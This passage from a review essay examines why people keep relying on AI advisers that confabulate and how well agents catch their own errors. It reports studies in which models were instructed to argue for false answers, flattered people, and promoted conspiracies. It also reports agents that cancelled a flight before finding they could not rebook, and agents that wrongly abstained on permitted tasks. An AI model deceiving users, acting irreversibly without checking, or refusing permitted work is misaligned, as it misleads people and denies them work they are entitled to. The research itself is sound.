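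Abandoning an algorithm is unusually easy in the laboratory. Participants in the admissions experiments had to make all ten forecasts themselves even if they had bet on the model, so rejecting it meant no extra work. Someone who gives up a chatbot has to do the research or writing themselves. Participants also had to choose a single forecaster for all the rounds, whereas a chatbot user can check its answers, or keep using it to correct grammar but stop asking it for court cases.

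Participants who saw the model perform learned the correct answer right after each practice forecast. Chatbot users often never find out that an answer was wrong. Kotchka's errors were discovered because his opponent's lawyers looked up his citations. When users don't discover errors, even a strong aversion to visible errors would cause few people to stop using chatbots.

In other respects, the forecasting experiments may understate how users react to confabulation. Missing by 20 percentiles is normal when forecasting something uncertain. None of the experiments tested an error like an invented court case, which is entirely false rather than imprecise and may lead a user to wonder what else the system has made up.

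Familiarity with a chatbot probably makes one mistake count for less, but expertise may make people react more strongly to it. In the experiment in *Training and AI Aversion*, people trained in a prediction task reduced the weight they gave to an AI's advice more than untrained people did after seeing it do badly. They also increased that weight more after the AI had beaten them. They were therefore more responsive to results in general, and may have been overreacting to single results, good or bad.

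Conversation could change the outcome as well. Jones and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments offered advice in a fixed form, such as a number or a short written explanation. A conversation gives users more evidence of an adviser's competence, but it also gives the adviser more chances to persuade them.

Aversion to algorithms isn't universal, even for numerical advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's, and it cites earlier research in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err. This preference is weaker when people choose between the algorithm and their own estimates, as they did in most of the forecasting experiments. Participants in those experiments were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecast than over their own.

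## The case that people keep relying on AI that has been wrong

The main rival to the aversion view holds that people trust conversational AI from the first exchange and lose that trust only when someone shows them that it was wrong. Chatbot users rarely get such proof, so an assistant could mislead them many times without losing much influence. Employers and designers would then have less reason to worry about people giving up good systems and more to worry about people following bad answers.

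The best evidence for this view comes from four preregistered experiments by Jones and colleagues. They controlled how often an adviser was right, and in most of the experiments they compared people who learned the correct answers with people who did not.

### Five conversations with an adviser

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. The students got 49% right, about the same as guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. The students knew only that the advisor might not always be correct. The conversations averaged a little over a minute, and after each one the students answered again and saw the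 right answer.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It argued for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. These conversations covered questions the students felt sure about, although they had got two of the four wrong. The fifth measured how much influence the adviser still had. It covered a question the student felt unsure about, and the adviser always argued against the student's answer.

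In that last conversation, 95% of students switched to the adviser's answer if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues assume that a student with confidence $c$ would have changed answer by chance with probability $(1-c)/2$, which averaged 40% because the students were so unsure. The 61% is above that rate, so the always-wrong adviser still had some influence after four exposed errors. Students rated their willingness to follow this adviser in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, so many took advice from a source they considered unreliable.

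The adviser lost more influence on questions where students felt confident. Among students it disagreed with, the share who switched to its wrong answer fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth.

Following an adviser after four errors can be reasonable. Under the tally rule for calibrated trust, four errors in a row lower an expected accuracy of 90% to 75% if that expectation rested on experience worth 20 answers, and to 50% if it rested on five. An adviser that is right 75% of the time is still worth following over a near coin toss, but one that is right 50% of the time is not. The students also had more specific evidence, because the always-wrong adviser had disagreed with them twice before and they had been right both times. A rate of 61% is probably too high, but it is weaker evidence of blind trust than it first appears.

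### The same advisers without feedback

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who never saw the correct answers. In the last conversation, 90% switched to the adviser's answer if the adviser had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time, and 89% if it had always been wrong.

When nobody tells people the answer, one of the main clues they use to judge an adviser is how often it agrees with what they know. In ordinary use, a bad adviser contradicts that knowledge more often than a good one does. The design had removed this clue, because every adviser agreed with the student in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in the other two. A bad adviser's errors can also be obvious. In an older experiment that Jones and colleagues discuss, people guessed the dates of historical events with the help of an adviser. An adviser who dates the US constitution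 to 1450 is clearly wrong, but a wrong choice between two plausible answers is not as easy to recognize.

The students still noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They also said afterwards that the always-wrong adviser had made more mistakes than the always-right one. Yet in the last conversation they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

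Reliance was already near 90%, so a good record could not raise it much further. The third experiment avoided this problem with a much harder test of the adviser's influence. In the last conversation, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. Half had conversations with the AI, while the others saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct.

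| Students who ended on the adviser's answer | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, unsure of the question | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, unsure of the question | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, sure of the question | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, sure of the question | 38% | not tested | 48% |
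| Experiment 3: hint with feedback | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| Experiment 3: hint without feedback | 19% | not tested | 16% |

Students again told good advisers from bad ones when they received feedback. Without it, the always-wrong adviser persuaded slightly more students than the always-right one, 48% against 38%, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. Still, an AI that had been wrong four times out of four persuaded almost half of the students to abandon a correct answer they felt sure of.

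A user who trusts a reliable assistant to the right degree will still accept some of its errors. By the last conversation, students with feedback had learned that two of their four confident answers were wrong and that the adviser had been right about all four. Deferring to the adviser was sensible, but it led 67% of them to give up a correct answer.

### Human advisers and a newer model

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. Some of the 263 people making decisions talked to the AI, and the others talked to another participant, who had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Everyone received feedback, and the adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations.

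Across all five conversations, people's final answer matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human's 65%. The difference was already large in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. When the adviser disagreed with people, 83% switched to the AI's answer and 50% to the human's.

This is strong evidence that GPT-5 argues better than an ordinary person, but weak evidence that people prefer advice because it comes from an AI. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Most of those with the AI recognised it, but those with a human did no better than chance at telling which they had. The human advisers were also poor advocates, so experts would have been a fairer comparison. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. Even when arguing for the right answer, the human advisers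 said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

A good record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, 90% of people accepted the AI's answer if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect an AI to behave more consistently than a person, or that the human advisers may have explained even correct answers too badly to get credit for them.

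The researchers conclude that trust in AI starts high and "is lost rather than gained". Their evidence that trust is lost is stronger than their evidence that it isn't gained. In their planned comparison, acceptance of the always-right AI rose from 83% to 90%, which could be chance. But the AI had argued for a true answer more often in the conversations used for the 83% baseline. An unplanned comparison that corrected for this showed a rise from 74% to 90%.

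### Who resists a false answer

Knowing the answer gives people some protection against false arguments. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI's record could not affect the result. Among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, a false argument worked almost as well as a true one. Among those who were 90% confident, the true argument worked better by about 17 percentage points. However, people mostly ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, and confidence is a poor guide to knowledge. Answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time.

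People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to mislead in those subjects. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat harder to mislead.

The experiments may overstate how persuasive an ordinary confabulation is, because the model was instructed to defend its answer. Even so, it conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it had to argue for something false. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-10 size. The model was told to argue for day 5, when the correct answer is day 9, and it conceded 54% of the time. A model without such instructions might concede more often. However, Jones and colleagues point out that an adviser may be more convincing when its errors are accidental.

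Each experiment also took place in a single session, whereas many people use the same assistant for months. The students in the first three experiments came from one American university. Only they faced advisers without feedback, and GPT-5 was not tested under that condition.

### When a wrong answer costs money

Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for right answers, so some may not have tried very hard. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether money makes people more careful. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers picked details that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

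In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Every question included a reminder of these rules. The table shows the results, with wrong answers calculated by subtraction.

| | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI available, no money | 11% | 2% | 87% |
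| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI less often, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. But people with access to the AI still did far worse than people without it. By these figures, those with access would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without. Declining every question would have avoided any loss, both for them and for the language models that Kalai and colleagues tested with similar penalties.

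The AI advice did harm mainly by making people far too confident. An earlier experiment in the series used the same payments and asked people after each question how sure they were. Average confidence was 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it. With these payments, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence, so people with AI advice chose sensibly given what they believed.

The participants didn't know that the advice was usually wrong, which weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that its inaccuracy rules out sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Many had probably used assistants that were right far more often, and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all frequently answered five of the six questions correctly. The experiments do show how much people rely on AI before they have any evidence about its accuracy on the task. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically,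 as AI summaries do in search engines, and it reduced the share of questions that people declined from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake.

### Fluency and warmth

People who cannot check whether an answer is true may judge it by how it is written. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information with a curt one that gave correct answers. Users rated the two equally highly, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

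Users may have noticed the errors even though they rated the systems equally. The systems differed in both style and accuracy, so the errors may have lowered the ratings while the eloquence raised them by the same amount. To tell whether this happened or users simply missed the errors, researchers would also need to test an eloquent system that was right and a curt one that was wrong. In either case, good writing can make up for false content, which makes it harder for users to match their trust to a system's accuracy.

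A conversational style can have a similar effect. People are often wary of what a machine tells them because they assume it lacks human intuition and judgment. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that a more conversational chatbot weakened this assumption, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". In *The Decision to Verify*, an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that warmth also made users more likely to agree with incorrect answers. Some users always checked the answers and others never did.

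People may also react less negatively to an error if the chatbot seems human-like. In Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg's *Can you imagine?* (2025), a confabulated answer from a customer service chatbot reduced satisfaction less if people perceived the chatbot as human-like. Satisfaction is different from reliance, but customers who stay satisfied have less reason to leave.

Jones and colleagues looked for the tactics that worked best in the conversations they studied. An AI adviser that flattered the participant in its first message had about 2.5 times the odds of success. Because the researchers did not control when the AI flattered people, they cannot be sure that the flattery caused the agreement. Flattery was not essential, since GPT-5 was very persuasive despite flattering people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

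People may even come to trust AI more after it has misled them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI changed beliefs substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it, and rated the AI as more informative. When the researchers later corrected the false claims, the effect on belief reversed.

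### Teachers who had the evidence in front of them

Most people in these studies could not easily tell that the AI was wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave experts the information they needed to spot the error. They asked more than 1,300 teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work in their own subject. Each teacher saw a checklist of what the student had got right and wrong, and a score of 5 out of 10 that supposedly came from either an AI or a human colleague. The score was always wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2.

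When the suggested score was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 22% further from the correct mark if the score was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague. When the suggested score was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that the teachers deferred to the AI even though most said they did not want to use AI for grading, and they rated it as less fair, competent and accountable than a human colleague. Younger, better educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most, though they might seem the best qualified to supervise such a system. Students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment also followed an adviser that they rated as unreliable, so people who report low trust in a system may still fail to catch its errors.

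Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more able and responsible. A strict score may look rigorous, and people may expect rigour from a machine. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers assigned the labels and scores at random but only measured the teachers' opinions. A teacher who had already accepted the score might have rated its source more highly to justify the decision.

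The experiment used a single score, so it did not test how teachers would respond to an AI they had already caught making mistakes. The teachers also did not choose to consult the AI. Steven Shaw, who studies how people defer to AI, warns in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that showing people an AI-generated answer is different from letting them decide when and how to use a live assistant. But teachers in schools that adopt automatic grading may well have to review scores they did not ask for, as the teachers in the experiment did.

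### How much feedback explains

Whether people get feedback explains much of the conflict between these findings and the evidence for algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true result after every practice forecast, and those who saw the algorithm's errors became less willing to bet on it. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on a bad adviser fell when people saw the right answers and stayed high when they did not.

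Both lines of research found that AI advisers lose more influence than human advisers after making errors. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, when an adviser with a mixed record disagreed with people, acceptance of the AI's answer fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last, while acceptance of the human's answer fell from 50% to 45%. Prahl and Van Swol's students likewise turned away from a computer's advice much more than from a person's after the same error. An AI can lose more influence than a human and still end up with more, because it started with more. Both experiments compared small groups, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

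The role of feedback also explains how an honest user can end up with too much trust. Suppose an assistant is right with probability $a$, and the user discovers a share $d$ of its errors and counts every other answer as right. The assistant will then appear to be right at a rate of

$$1 - d(1-a).$$

If an AI model is right 80% of the time and the user discovers a quarter of its errors, it will appear to be right 95% of the time, because the user counts only the errors they noticed. Jones and colleagues expect this to be common outside the laboratory. Feedback on financial or career advice can take years, and a failed job application has many possible causes. Some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer.

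Outside the experiments, feedback may also come from someone the user has reason to doubt. Participants in the experiments got theirs from the researchers' own software, which they had no cause to question. Kotchka heard about his false citations from his sister's lawyers, who wanted him to lose, and he left the brief as it was. The experiments don't show how people weigh an AI's word against an opponent's.

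Even reliable feedback does not always stop people from following wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and an optional AI assistant whose accuracy they secretly controlled. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. In the third experiment, they paid people for each right answer and gave them feedback, but a faulty assistant still made them less accurate. People with more trust in AI or a lower need for cognition were more likely to follow it.

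One reason may be that feedback on past answers gives people little help in predicting which later answers will be wrong. Someone can learn from it that an assistant is right 80% of the time, and if that is better than they could do alone, following every answer may still be their best policy. To do better, they need a way to recognise the wrong 20%. The checklist gave the Greek teachers a way to do this, but many did not use it fully.

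It is also unclear why students in the first experiment so often followed an adviser that had failed four times in a row, when people in the forecasting experiments turned against an algorithm for ordinary inaccuracy. The form of the choice probably matters. The forecasters had to decide once, on the algorithm's record alone, whether to rely on it for all the remaining rounds, while the students heard a new argument each time and could find it convincing whatever they thought of its source. In the third experiment, 21% of students with feedback accepted the always-wrong adviser's answer after a conversation, compared with 6% after a bare hint. Good arguments seem to make up for part of a bad record. However, feedback lowered reliance on both hints and conversations, and the experiment was too small to show clearly whether it reduced one more than the other.

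## Whether agents can catch their own fabrications

People who expect agents to confabulate less and those who expect them to confabulate more both accept that agents make errors as they work, but they disagree about how many of those errors an agent will catch before it reports to the user. If a model gets a share $q$ of its claims wrong, and a check misses a share $\beta$ of those errors, then a share $q\beta$ of its claims are errors that reach the user. With a 10% error rate and a check that misses 30% of errors, that is 3% of claims.

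How much a second check helps depends on which errors it misses. If it also misses 30% of errors, but at random, only 0.9% of claims will be wrong after both checks. If it misses exactly the errors that the first one missed, the figure stays at 3%. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) argues that checks leave the most errors behind when the checker and the model fail in the same ways, and advises developers to make the two as different as possible.

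Developers can ask the same model to reread its answer, have a second model review it, require the model to abstain when evidence is missing, or give the agent a tool that checks the claim against external evidence. These checks differ mainly in how much they depend on the knowledge that produced the error.

### The same model rereads its answer

Rereading is the easiest check to run. The software puts the model's answer back into the prompt with an instruction to look for mistakes. This can expose an arithmetic error or a contradiction between two paragraphs, but it gives the model no new facts. If a model invented a birthday because the real one was missing from its training text, it still won't have the real date when it rereads its answer.

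Models also overlook errors that they have the knowledge to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how well models corrected errors in their own output and the same kind of errors in text from an outside source. The gap, which the paper calls the self-correction blind spot, averaged 64.5% across models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Forcing a model to write a correction marker such as "Wait" shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average without further training. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that models do not start looking for errors, and newer models that reason at length before answering may well have this problem less.

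A model may also find its own mistakes unusually plausible. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge answers to questions about medical images. The analysis adjusted for how readily each judge accepts wrong answers in general and how plausible each model's wrong answers are. All six judges still accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

The pattern was less consistent on difficult mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both worst at spotting Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, so GPT-5 caught its own errors more often than Gemini's. All three judges were best at spotting the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models. How convincing an error looks seems to matter at least as much as which model made it, so self-checking may not improve automatically as models do.

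### A second model reviews it

A model with different training data from the one that wrote a text should miss different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean, each with five planted errors. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed them in 900 sessions in total.

No single review found most of the errors. On average, GPT-5.4 found just under 40% of them and Claude, reviewing in a new session, found 27%. When the score included false alarms, the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Asking Claude for a second review in the same conversation gave a significantly worse score than one review in a new session.

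Pairs of reviews did better. Two Claude reviews found 64 of the 150 errors (43%), while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 85 (57%). Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 145 errors for which Song could compare them, they found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. Much of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from combining different models.

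The 57% is also at the high end of Song's results. Across runs, mixed pairs found between 45% and 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30% and 43%. The scoring program looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have missed errors that Claude found.

A second model can also introduce errors. The outside reviewers raised 1,995 false alarms, including 136 in which a reviewer said a feature or tool did not exist because the reviewer did not recognize it. The 136 figure comes from a keyword count that nobody checked by hand. An agent that followed such advice would delete something correct.

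Reviewers have particular trouble noticing omissions. GPT-5.4 found 58% of the planted factual errors but only 21% of the missing functions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models on flawed chains of reasoning and found that they, like human readers, had more trouble spotting a missing premise than a contradiction or an invented detail. An agent's report has the same kind of gap when it doesn't mention that a search failed or that the agent never ran a test.

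### Whether teams do better with equal computation

Many agent products use teams of models in which some members plan or do the work and others criticise it. A team usually generates far more text than a single model, so it may do better just because it uses more computation. Tran and Kiela (2026) removed this advantage in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by giving one model and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes while reasoning. The questions required several linked facts, and neither the single model nor the teams could use search.

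| Thinking tokens allowed | Single model | Team working in sequence | Team debating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

In the debate design, two models answer the question and criticise each other, and a third step chooses the final answer. Of the five designs, this is the closest to review by a second model, but it only matched a single model even with the largest token budget. The teams' lead at 100 tokens means little, because Tran and Kiela found that such a small budget produced no useful reasoning in either design.

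They also offer a theoretical reason. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent has in its prompt and notes, and $M$ the messages that members of a team pass on. If the team produces $M$ only from $C$, then

$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer, but it cannot add any. The argument assumes that the single agent makes good use of everything in $C$. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the team working in sequence did better than the single model.

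The inequality does not cover a reviewer with information the first model lacks, or a tool that fetches new evidence, since both add information from outside $C$. Tran and Kiela built each team from copies of one model, so their results are evidence against adding more copies, but much weaker evidence about Song's mixed pairs.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also compared single agents and teams with matched computation, but on tasks with tools, such as web browsing and software engineering. When team members worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, the team amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. A central coordinator that checked the results reduced this to 4.4, limiting a problem that the team design had created. Teams ranged from 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis to 70% worse on planning. Extra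 agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent got more than about 45% of a task set right.

One of the most impressive results for a team of agents comes from structural engineering. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a team that turns a description of a building frame into a computer model of it. Over ten attempts at each of 20 frames, the team was right 99% of the time. An earlier team whose agents worked strictly in sequence was right 91% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone 37%, and GPT-4o alone 0%.

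The new team's checkpoints are ordinary programs. One compares the number of planned construction steps with the number of storeys, and another looks for duplicate points and for beams that end where no point exists. If a check fails, the agents try again, up to five times. Such programs do not share a model's blind spots, but they catch only the errors they were written to detect. In one trial of a version that used a single model throughout, an agent omitted the load on one girder, which the checkpoints could not catch because they did not cover loads.

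It is hard to tell how much the checkpoints contributed, because Geng and colleagues changed the models as well as the design and did not give both designs the same amount of computation. The earlier team ran entirely on Llama-3.3 70B. When the new design ran on essentially the same model, it averaged 79%, worse than the old design. It reached 99% only with a larger model for the reasoning steps, so the change of models probably explains much of the gain.

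### A rule forces abstention

An abstention gate is a program that blocks an answer when it has too little support. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built one that needs no access to the model's internals. It asks the question three times and measures how far the answers agree ($A$). It rephrases the question and measures how similar the new answer is ($P$). It then calculates what share of the answer's main words appear in the supplied text ($C$). All three range from 0 to 1, and the score is

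$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}.$$

The gate blocks the answer if $S$ exceeds 0.55, so the three measures must average at least 0.45 for an answer to pass.

Hintsanen tested the gate on 50 questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all long superseded. It blocked none of the correct answers to answerable questions. However, when two supplied sources contradicted each other and the right response was to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still got an answer past the gate in seven cases out of ten. The models picked one source and stuck to it. The lowest values in these cases were about 0.67 for agreement, 0.46 for rephrasing and 0.26 for shared words, and even an answer with all three would have passed:

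$$S = 1 - \frac{0.67 + 0.46 + 0.26}{3} \approx 0.54.$$

The gate measures whether an answer is stable and resembles the supplied text, so it can miss a false claim that the model repeats every time or copies from an inaccurate page.

A plain instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient worked better on these questions. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have abstained, though each declined one of the ten answerable questions. Adding the gate didn't change their overall results. The gate helped GPT-3.5-turbo, which often ignored the instruction. On 100 questions with no supporting text, that model abstained 62 times when told to, and the gate blocked all 100 answers. But this test counted every answer as a failure, even a true one, so a program that blocked everything would have scored perfectly.

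An agent that takes actions also needs to recognize when to abstain. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent can properly complete one task in each pair, while the other contains a single change that should stop it, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. An agent gets credit only if it completes the first and stops at the second, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%.

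Some agents abstained too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, they cancelled it, found no suitable replacement, and then told the user they could not rebook. A check that examined only the final message would have passed it as an honest admission. The check has to run before the cancellation to prevent the harm.

Strict gates can also stop agents from completing tasks they are allowed to complete. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) tested this by removing needed evidence from permitted tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a recent model, wrongly abstained in 55.3% of these cases, but the rate fell to 30.8% when it could look up the missing evidence. The higher rate partly reflects reasonable caution, since the agent had no way to learn that it was allowed to act. The lower rate is harder to excuse, but the drop shows that agents can avoid many wrong abstentions when they can look up what is missing.

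### A tool tests the claim

A tool can supply evidence that does not come from any model, and the best test of this concerns links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) first measured how often AI systems cite dead links. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy of the page. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed and had since gone offline.

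On 100 research questions, two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, which is lower than the average for the models with ordinary search. Almost three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, which cited 113 per question compared with 41 for OpenAI's. The agents' higher average therefore may not show that longer work produces more confabulation.

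A fairer comparison is between Gemini 2.5 Pro as a deep research agent and the same model with ordinary search. The model invented 4.8% of its links with ordinary search and nearly three times that share as an agent. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend addresses from the pages it has retrieved into plausible new ones, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened. They could not confirm either idea from outside the companies. If the second is right, developers could remove most invented links by making the software reject any address the agent has not visited.

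The archive is incomplete, so some "invented" links may once have led to real pages that it never saved. A second test compared academic fields, using 168,021 links from three models. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare. GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question, over four times as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its share of dead links was twice as high.

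Rao and colleagues then gave the same three models a link checker, an 83-line program that opens each address and, if the page is missing, looks for it in the archive. While answering 435 questions, the models could run the checker, replace bad links and check again.

| Model | Dead links without the checker | With the checker | Links the checker could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
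| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

These are large improvements for such a simple tool, but the true rates of dead links are probably somewhat higher. The checker could not classify links whose sites blocked automated visits, required payment or took too long to respond. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share applies to each model, about 2% of the links from GPT-5.1 and Claude were dead but unclassified, which is more than the share the checker confirmed as dead.

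The 0.6% for GPT-5.1 also seems inconsistent with a breakdown of all the links that model proposed, in which 1.8% were probably invented and another 0.6% had gone offline. The breakdown may include links the model later replaced. GPT-5.1 gave only 11 links per question in this experiment, so it may have improved partly by citing less.

A link checker works only if the model acts on its results. In a preliminary experiment with gpt-5-nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of the final links were not live. The model called the checker but then proposed the flagged addresses again. Forty-eight invented links remained, some after 14 rounds of correction.

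### What a link check leaves behind

A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Suppose an agent's report has 100 citations, of which 10 point to invented pages and 20 to real pages that do not support the claim. A link check catches 9 of the 10 invented pages, and the agent deletes those citations. The report now has 91 citations, and 21 of them are bad:

| | Before the check | After the check |
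|---|---|---|
| Citations | 100 | 91 |
| Invented pages | 10 | 1 |
| Real pages that do not support the claim | 20 | 20 |
| Share of citations that are bad | 30% | 23% |

The check removed 90% of the reference failures but cut the share of bad citations by less than a quarter, to 23%. Replacing the nine links instead of deleting them would leave that share about the same. If the new pages failed to support their claims as often as the agent's other real pages did (20 in 90), two of the nine would be bad, and the report would have 23 bad citations out of 100.

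The imbalance can be larger in real reports. On HalluHard's research questions, GPT-5.2 with search made about seven times as many claims citing a real source that didn't support them as claims with a reference failure.

Catching the remaining errors requires reading the source. Like HalluHard's checker, the checking agent in *DeepFact* (2026) searches in rounds until it has enough evidence. It also reads the whole report to understand a claim in context, and it asks detailed questions of each document because a summary may omit the deciding detail. This method is far more powerful than a link check, but a language model does the reading, so it has the same blind spots as other model reviewers.

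A source that supports a claim may itself be wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that checks the claim, its citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability together. Nobody therefore knows how many errors would remain if an agent combined all the available checks.

### Finding the step that went wrong

An agent that knows its answer is wrong still has to find where it went wrong, or it may repeat the mistake. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They collected 693 records of agents at work, 443 of which ended in a plausible but wrong answer. For each of those, human annotators identified the first step whose correction would have led to the right answer. Thirteen models then read the records and tried to name that step.

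The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the faulty step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Models did worst when the faulty step was a misuse of a tool, which five leading commercial models found 11.6% of the time on average. Models had trouble even deciding whether the final answer was wrong. GPT-5 was right 70.6% of the time, but always answering "wrong" would have been right 64% of the time.

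The researchers deliberately chose hard records, discarding every case on which four models agreed. Even the human annotators initially agreed on the faulty step only 78% of the time. But the records were short, averaging fewer than eight steps, while the deep research runs that annotators checked for DeepHalluBench averaged about 155 actions. GPT-5's success rate fell from 40.3% on records of up to five steps to 23.9% on those with eleven or more. Showing GPT-5 one step at a time raised its overall rate from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens.

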